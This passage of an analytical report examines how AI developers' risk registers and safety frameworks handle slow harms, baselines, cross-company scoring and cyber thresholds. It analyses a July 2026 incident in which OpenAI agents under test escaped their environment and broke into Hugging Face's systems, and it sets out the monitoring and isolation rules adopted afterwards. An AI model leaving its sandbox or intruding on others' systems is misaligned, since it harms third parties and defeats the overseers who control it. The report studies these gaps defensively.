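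But moving a harm to another policy only helps if that policy covers the harm and provides for measuring it and acting on it. The Model Spec describes how a model should behave, so a reader wouldn't expect it to contain an estimate of how many people are being harmed or a level at which the company has to act. A ban on political campaigning doesn't apply to a user who has grown attached to a chatbot. A company that excludes a harm from its framework should therefore record, in as little as a single row, where the harm went, who is responsible for it there, and what result would bring it back.

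### Arguments that slow harms can be catastrophic

The defence is weaker if slow harms can be as bad as sudden ones, as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues. The paper contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable AI, with accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic upheaval interact and weaken society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that society would once have survived causes it to collapse.

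A register that lists events separately would be bad at recording harm that builds up across several disruptions. Each disruption might be too small for its own entry. The final shock might have an entry, but the assessor would underestimate its harm if they assumed that earlier disruptions had not weakened society.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs human writers and audiences. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions need people less, and people lose some of their influence over them.

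Voting and consumer choice would still exist but might have less effect. Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. For instance, companies that no longer rely on workers could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system seizes power.

In the gradual scenario, every system might obey its owner perfectly. An entry for loss of control, as Meta and the EU Code describe it, would therefore not cover this scenario, despite the similar names.

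Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last person or machine in the chain of causes. They add structural risks, which arise when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives. For example, if AI helped one country locate another's hidden nuclear weapons, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. A crisis could then become more dangerous even though nothing had malfunctioned and nobody had misused anything.

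OpenAI's framework relies on much the same division. It considers separate safeguards for two of the main ways a risk can materialise, through a malicious user or a misaligned model. A structural risk may involve neither, so a writer working through both lists of safeguards would find nothing to record.

Slow harms leave time to respond, as many countries did with smoking, and this is the most natural answer to these arguments. But the response can take decades. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Gradual disempowerment is also an unusually hard case, because people would be losing the power to respond.

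Another answer is that AI systems which reliably follow people's wishes could help them notice the loss and resist it. For example, a voter could ask an assistant to read a proposed law and explain whom it favours. This would help individuals but wouldn't remove the competition that pushes institutions to replace people. A company that kept its human staff on principle could still lose customers to one that replaced them.

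Disruptions may not build up as the accumulative hypothesis predicts, because societies often recover between shocks and some disruptions may cancel each other out, as when a wave of online fraud makes people more careful about false news. The hypothesis is also hard to disprove unless someone specifies which disruptions make which others worse. A register can partly address this if the entry for each risk names the other listed risks it makes worse and gives the evidence.

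None of the three works gives a probability that a company could copy into a register, but they do give good reasons to think that a harm's speed is a poor guide to its severity. A criterion based on how bad a harm could become and how hard it would be to reverse would keep most of the benefits of the present criteria without automatically excluding slow harms.

### Four ways to write the entry

Suppose the company with 50 million users decides to record dependence after all. It can't observe serious harm directly, so it uses surveys to estimate a proxy, which is the share of users who talk to the chatbot for more than four hours a day and have nobody else to confide in. At present this is 1 in 1,000 users, or 50,000 people, and the company believes that about a tenth of them come to serious harm each year. It could write the entry in any of these ways:

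| Format | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator crossing a level | "The chatbot is always available and remembers personal details. The share of heavy, isolated users may rise above 2 in 1,000 for two quarters running. About 10,000 people a year would then come to serious harm." |
| Standing condition with a trend | "Heavy, isolated use affects 1 in 1,000 users and seriously harms about 5,000 people a year. The share has risen by 10 per cent with each of the last three releases." |
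| Chronic risk register | "Dependence on AI companions. Contributors: five chatbot companies, app shops and a shortage of therapists. Effects: worse mental health and fewer close relationships. Next review: one year." |
| Hazard analysis of the wider system | "The product team extends the chatbot's memory because use goes up. It receives no information about users' health, so it can't see that dependence is going up too." |

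The first format turns a slow change into a dated event, so the change fits the standard template and can have an owner and a planned response. Developers already write some thresholds this way, such as OpenAI's threshold for a sustained acceleration of AI progress. One of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios compares two rates, with new capabilities appearing faster than the company's evaluation processes can keep up.

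This format misses any harm that stays just under the threshold. A share of 1.9 in 1,000 would never trigger a response, even if it lasted ten years and affected 95,000 people at any time. Staff can also improve the indicator without reducing the harm. If the company cut off every conversation after four hours, its figure would fall to zero, but the same people might continue with a competitor's chatbot.

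The second format would include the 1.9 in 1,000, because it records the level and direction of the harm whether or not it exceeds a limit. Strictly, a harm that is already happening is an issue, and only the possibility that it gets worse is a risk. The weakness of this format is that it never requires anyone to act, so staff could write "rising slowly" every quarter for years. A developer would probably do best to combine the two formats, recording the current level and trend in the row along with a limit that triggers a response.

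The third format separates slow risks from sudden ones. The British government did this in July 2025, when it published a *Chronic Risks Analysis* alongside its National Risk Register, which covers acute emergencies such as floods and attacks. The analysis defines chronic risks as continuing challenges that erode the economy, communities, way of life or national security, generally over a longer period. Chronic risks usually require a change of policy rather than an emergency plan and people ready to carry it out.

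With separate registers for slow and sudden risks, dependence doesn't have to be ranked against bioterrorism and can have its own scales and review dates. But managers may treat the register of slow risks as less important and seldom read it. Links between slow and sudden risks are central to Kasirzadeh's argument, and separate registers can hide them unless the entries refer to each other.

A register of this kind may suit a government or an industry body better than a single developer. The British government can change laws and fund mental health care, but a developer can change only its own products. A shared register could also add up the 1,000 cases at each of five companies, which no company would do by itself. To make this possible, each company would have to measure dependence in the same way and share its figures.

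The fourth format records the conditions that allow harm to build up. One way to find them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for complex systems such as aircraft. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. Finally, they look for decisions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and for reasons somebody might make them.

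In the invented entry, the product team makes a normal decision on the information it has, and no part of the system fails. The analysis shows that the team lacks figures on users' well-being, which suggests that it should see them before it approves a change. None of the other three formats would point to this remedy as directly.

But STPA doesn't produce a likelihood, so the company can't use it to check whether the risk is below a limit. The results also depend on where the analysts draw the boundary. If they include only the company's own teams, they will miss the competitor whose more affectionate chatbot put pressure on the product team. For gradual loss of human influence, the boundary might have to include most of the economy, and no single developer has the access or the authority to study that.

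### How comparing each model with the last hides the total

Whichever format the developer uses, the entry needs a baseline. In fisheries research, "shifting baselines" means that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so nobody notices the full decline. AI developers release models so often that they can make the same mistake within two or three years.

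Suppose the company reviews a diffuse harm only if a new model increases its rate by at least 20 per cent over the previous model. If each release increases the rate of serious harm by 10 per cent, none leads to a review. After 12 releases, the rate is about 3.1 times what it was (1.1 to the power of 12), and the 5,000 people a year have become about 15,700. If the number of users has also doubled, the total is about 31,400, but a report that gives only the rate won't show the increase due to user growth.

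The company would catch this much earlier if it compared each model with the last one it had reviewed. The second release would then be 21 per cent worse than that model and would need a review.

One of Meta's triggers for a new report is a substantial increase in computing power over the last version with a published report, so small increases can add up to trigger one. But Meta also presumes that minor modifications keep the risk level of the model they are based on, even if they increase relevant capabilities. Someone would have to check whether 12 minor modifications together amount to a major one.

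OpenAI's biological threshold has a better baseline for this purpose, since the tools available in 2021 don't change when the company releases a new model. Its safeguard requirements are less stable, because OpenAI may adjust them if it can confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

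These conditions are sensible for a single adjustment. But over several rounds, each change could be small compared with the risk competitors had already created, while protection across the industry steadily weakened. OpenAI could prevent this in its own case by also comparing every adjustment with the safeguards it required in April 2025.

The safest row for a diffuse harm would contain three comparisons: with the previous model, with a fixed date, and with the best available estimate of a world without the technology. The last comparison gets harder every year, because there are fewer people who have never used a chatbot but otherwise resemble those who have. A company that wants to know in 2030 how much dependence its products have caused would need to run its first survey now.

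## Comparing frameworks and finding what a register has missed

A reviewer can look for gaps in a framework by comparing it with other companies' frameworks, or by checking whether it covered an incident that happened later. Comparison is good for finding practices to copy, but it can't reveal a risk that every company has overlooked, whereas an incident sometimes can.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

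The most detailed comparison is probably SaferAI's. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies on METR's list against 65 criteria they derived from Campos and colleagues' work. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each part, the criteria the researchers considered most important count for more.

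A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 10 per cent for a bare mention. The higher scores are 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher set the initial scores for the first three parts and another set those for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can see which passage the researchers relied on.

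| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
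| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Best practices combined** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row uses the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the practices behind these scores would score three times the median. It would gain least in analysis and evaluation, where even the best existing practices are weak.

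### What the twelve frameworks leave out

Meta scored 41 per cent on risk modelling and xAI 31 per cent, while the other ten companies scored between 4 and 29 per cent. xAI sets out five steps by which AI could help someone design a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues found no other risk model like it in any framework. None of the twelve companies attaches a probability or a severity to its risk models.

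Cohere came last overall but scored highest, at 75 per cent, on prioritising the most likely and severe risks. It rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but doesn't apply these ratings to scenarios. NVIDIA scores each risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but doesn't connect the scores to scenarios either. Several parts of a complete entry therefore already exist in different companies' documents.

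All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent on finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, could uncover some. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of them describes a process designed to find risks outside its existing list. This is the most worrying result for coverage, because nine of the twelve monitor only two to four risk domains and their lists largely overlap.

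The companies also give few measurable targets for safeguards against misuse. One such target could be that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass a model's restrictions succeed, but no company scored above 10 per cent for stating targets of this kind. If a register had a column for control indicators, the required values would be blank or vague for all twelve companies.

### How far to trust the scores

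The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company with careful private practices scores badly if its framework is short, and a company can score well even if it breaks its promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, some of which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests in July 2025. The final version, published that August, omitted these thresholds.

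The scores also don't measure whether a promised process would work. A company can get credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

The scoring also involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Cohere scored no more than 10 per cent for explaining its exclusions, although it says it leaves out nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because it considers the research on their likelihood too immature. Another assessor could reasonably have scored it higher, even if they found the explanation unconvincing.

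SaferAI also has an interest in the result. It helped G42 write the framework that came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and it developed the approach on which the criteria are based. A company that manages risk well in a different way could lose marks for not using SaferAI's method.

The scores are now a historical baseline because they predate the 2026 frameworks from Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. For Anthropic, the researchers assessed version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, rather than the February 2026 version, which introduced Risk Reports.

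### Why rating schemes disagree

SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta in its index.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each scheme counts. They looked only at frameworks. Meta's made more explicit promises about risk modelling and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary language, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other schemes also count evidence such as safety research and model cards, which helps a company that does more than its framework commits it to do.

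A one-point gap means very little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising the scores on three of them from 25 to 50 per cent would add just over one point to a company's total, and two careful assessors could easily differ by that much.

The weights matter more. The first two parts are the most relevant to judging how well a company describes its risks. Averaging only those two puts OpenAI first with 30 per cent, Meta second with 25 and Anthropic third with 23.5, while Microsoft falls from joint sixth to tenth. The scores for the relevant criteria are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking for anyone choosing a framework as a model for writing entries.

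### Three companies' cyber thresholds side by side

To see whether one company's cyber threshold is stricter than another's, a reader has to put the entries themselves into the same columns, because none of these scores shows it. The table does this for OpenAI's April 2025 thresholds, Meta's April 2026 outcomes and xAI's August 2025 limit on harm, as Stelling and colleagues quote it.

| Entry | Cause | Event | Consequence |
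|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Existing kinds of cyberattack become more frequent | Missing from the row; defined elsewhere as thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Somebody hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own | "Catastrophe"; same definition |
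| Meta, Cyber 1 | A model automates an attack for less time or money than it would take without frontier AI | A break-in at an organisation with typical defences | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | A model finds flaws that would take expert teams a month or more | It exploits them in popular software | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| xAI | Missing from the definition | A "cyberterrorist" attack on critical infrastructure | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |

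OpenAI and xAI both give figures for the size of harm, so their thresholds can be ranked. An attack that killed nobody and caused $5 billion in damage would exceed xAI's limit but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Meta's threshold can't be ranked against these because Meta gives no figure for "large-scale" or "significant".

Even the ranking of OpenAI and xAI depends on which OpenAI document the reader uses. OpenAI's second framework, written to meet its legal duties, includes the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed 70 people would meet that definition but fall below xAI's figure for deaths.

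The top two cyber tiers in OpenAI's second framework are very similar to the High and Critical thresholds in its first. OpenAI therefore links nearly the same abilities to two definitions of harm, whose financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least 100. Anyone quoting one of these tiers should say which definition applies.

OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's Cyber 2 can't be ranked by the ability they require. Suppose a model can find one flaw in a popular web browser that would take an expert team six weeks to find. The flaw could fit Meta's description, but finding it wouldn't show that the model can break into many well-protected critical systems. Another model might break into many such systems through flaws that experts could find in a week. That model could reach OpenAI's level without meeting Meta's one-month condition.

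OpenAI's High level is probably easier to reach than Meta's Cyber 1, because Meta's outcome also requires a large harm. The targets sound similar, although neither company defines them exactly. A model that could break into an ordinary company but do little damage might reach High without reaching Cyber 1.

Meta's Cyber 1 entry is hard to compare across versions. The 2025 text that Stelling and colleagues quote involved a corporate network with best-practice protection, such as up-to-date software and multi-factor login. The 2026 version lowers the threshold by using an easier target but raises it by adding the large-scale harm. Whether Meta has become stricter depends on which change matters more for the model it is testing.

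A reviewer can use the table to compare how the frameworks would treat a hypothetical model. Suppose the model can break into a regional water company unaided, and the worst plausible attack would kill 150 people. Its ability would probably put it at OpenAI's High level, although 150 deaths is well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The deaths would exceed xAI's limit. Meta's classification would depend on whether 150 deaths counts as "large-scale".

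No row includes a likelihood, so none of these comparisons shows which company accepts the most risk. A reviewer should record "stricter", "looser" or "cannot tell" for each column and avoid combining these ratings into a single rank.

### The Hugging Face breach as a risk statement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI then traced it to a combination of its models, including an unreleased one, all of which were less likely than usual to refuse cyber requests.

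Before the incident, somebody at OpenAI could have written this entry:

*OpenAI tests models with strong hacking skills after reducing their refusals, and it does not monitor every test in which they use tools. During a test, AI agents may leave the closed environment and break into another company's systems. That company would have to contain the intrusion, and its users could lose data or services.*

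The cause passes Hillson's test because it was already true. OpenAI explained in August that its monitoring had concentrated on models in internal use and on the training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run that used tools. The writer would have needed to predict only that a capable model with fewer restrictions might get out, not the target or the method.

OpenAI had two frameworks in force at the time, the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework. The table compares each part of the statement with both.

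| Part of the statement | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| The model has strong hacking skills | Covered by the High threshold | Covered by the second cyber tier |
| OpenAI tests it with reduced refusals | Included as a way of testing models, but not as a source of risk | Missing from the cyber and loss-of-control descriptions |
| Agents leave the closed environment | Covered by the High row | Covered under loss of control, as evading the developer's controls |
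| They break into another company | Partly covered, but the High row is mainly about malicious actors | Partly covered: loss of control includes conduct that would be theft if a human did it |
| The other company and its users suffer harm | Missing; the harm from an escape is that OpenAI can no longer track other risks | Covered only if the harm is severe |

OpenAI had therefore anticipated the ability and the escape, but not that its own testing could be the cause or that another company could be the victim. A reviewer who checked only whether the framework mentioned models escaping, and not whether it covered the whole event, would have missed these gaps.

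The second row of the table contains the most serious gap. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says its tests should use a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, along with the best available supporting software. This is sensible, because testing a restricted model would underestimate what an attacker could get from it. But the model then has the fewest restrictions of its own during the test, so safety during the test depends entirely on the environment around it.

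The required safeguards were also poorly suited to testing. The High row requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include tests. The newer framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal use where a model might get around oversight. An unreleased model in a test could fall outside both descriptions.

An entry for testing wouldn't necessarily have prevented the breach, but somebody would have had to check whether monitoring was on.

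### Warning signs before the breach

The company also had evidence that it needed such an entry. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs that models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that the behaviour had emerged in the research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

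A register is useful here because staff can compare each near miss with the estimate in the entry. Suppose, with invented figures, that the estimate is 0.01 escapes a month, and staff then see three in two months. If escapes were independent and the estimate were right, the chance of seeing three or more would be less than one in 700,000. Staff could conclude that the estimate was wrong or that the escapes had a common cause, without waiting for another company to be harmed.

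OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests. In a risk register, each new kind of failure would also get a new or revised entry, so that other teams could check their own models for the same problem.

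### The dispute over OpenAI's highest level

The breach also tested whether outsiders could apply OpenAI's thresholds to a real event. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*) that several critics thought the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about whether they had.

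Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models reached Critical on a plain reading. But he conceded that the wording was disputable, because the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in this incident qualified.

Answering that question wouldn't have ended the dispute, because the other route to Critical, a new attack strategy against a well-protected target, has no severity condition. The two sides would still have had to agree on what counts as new and well protected. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, which implies that it hadn't given that rating to the models in the July breach.

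An earlier dispute shows how an entry's layout can cause confusion. In February, critics claimed that OpenAI had skipped required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it was treating as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were required only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction, which it said the model hadn't shown.

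That phrase appears in the High row, in the column describing the risk but not in the column listing the safeguards. A reader could reasonably treat it as a condition for the safeguards or only as part of the explanation. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by writing the condition next to the safeguard it applies to.

Johnson later argued that the agents in the Hugging Face breach clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards should have applied even under OpenAI's reading. But the requirement covers only large-scale internal deployment, so it is unclear whether it applies to a test.

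### What OpenAI changed after the breach

OpenAI's changes were mainly to its practices. It temporarily stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also introduced stronger isolation and wider monitoring. Several of the new rules would fit directly into a risk register:

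| Register field | OpenAI's rule or estimate |
|---|---|
| When the safeguard applies | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol; for Astra, all use with tools |
| Control target | An alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity |
| Required response | For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
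| Resources | Roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored activity uses |

These details from OpenAI's August post are much more specific than the safeguards in its framework. For example, an auditor could check whether alerts arrived within 30 minutes. The August rules also name evaluations, which fills the most important gap here.

They still allow up to an hour between detection and a pause, and an agent might break into another system in less time. On a bow-tie diagram, this monitoring would sit mostly to the right of the event because it limits the harm after an agent has begun to escape, while isolation belongs on the left. OpenAI's post gives no estimate of how likely another escape is, so a reader can't tell how much either safeguard reduces the risk.

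In November, OpenAI wrote that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. A model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These changes suit the July incident, since the old framework concentrated on release and the breach happened before release.

The framework itself has changed more slowly, and OpenAI plans to revise it. OpenAI said in Version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it placed Astra at that level under the existing thresholds.

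OpenAI also started publishing some of the evidence that a register needs. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which its models behave in ways it didn't intend. OpenAI released six reports with it, covering the previous six months. Reviewers can now look for the entry in the framework that matches each reported case, as the table above does for Hugging Face.

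### Testing coverage with more than one incident

One incident is a weak test of a whole framework, because a critic can choose an event that the company missed and the company can choose one that it covered. Reviewers should agree on a source of incidents and a period before they look at the entries. The period should start after the framework's publication, because the company may have written some entries in response to earlier events.

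They also need a strict rule for what counts as covered, or an entry as broad as "cyber misuse" will count as covering every cyber incident. A reasonable rule is that an entry covers an incident only if it includes the event and the kind of victim, and its safeguards apply in the setting where the incident happened. Two reviewers should judge each case separately and then compare their answers. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the entries are imprecise.

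Suppose a framework covers 15 out of 20 incidents, or 75 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 per cent, even if the incidents are a random sample. The five misses are more useful than the percentage. If four of them happened during testing, the company can look for other gaps in how the framework covers testing.

This method can test only for harms that have happened and been recorded. It cannot test for unprecedented disasters, and it would miss most diffuse harms.

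### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can apply these checks to published or internal entries. If a published entry is missing information, the reviewer should ask the company for it before concluding that nobody has considered it.

| Check | Sign that the entry fails |
|---|---|
| **Cause** | The cause is a guess about the model, with no test result or current fact behind it. |
| **Event** | Two readers disagree about whether a known incident counts. |
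| **Consequence** | The entry ends when a safeguard fails or the company loses money, before anyone outside is hurt. |
| **Setting** | The entry covers released models but not training, testing or internal use. |
| **Size and baseline** | Words such as "significant" or "meaningful" appear without a figure or a stated comparison. |
| **Likelihood** | The entry gives one label, such as "moderate", with no estimate behind it. |
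| **Safeguards** | The entry names a safeguard but not whether it is on, when it applies or when somebody last tested it. |
| **Response** | The company "may consider" acting, and nobody has a deadline. |
| **Review** | An incident or near miss has happened since the last review, and the entry hasn't changed. |
| **Exclusions** | A related risk is missing from the register, with no reason and no link to another policy. |
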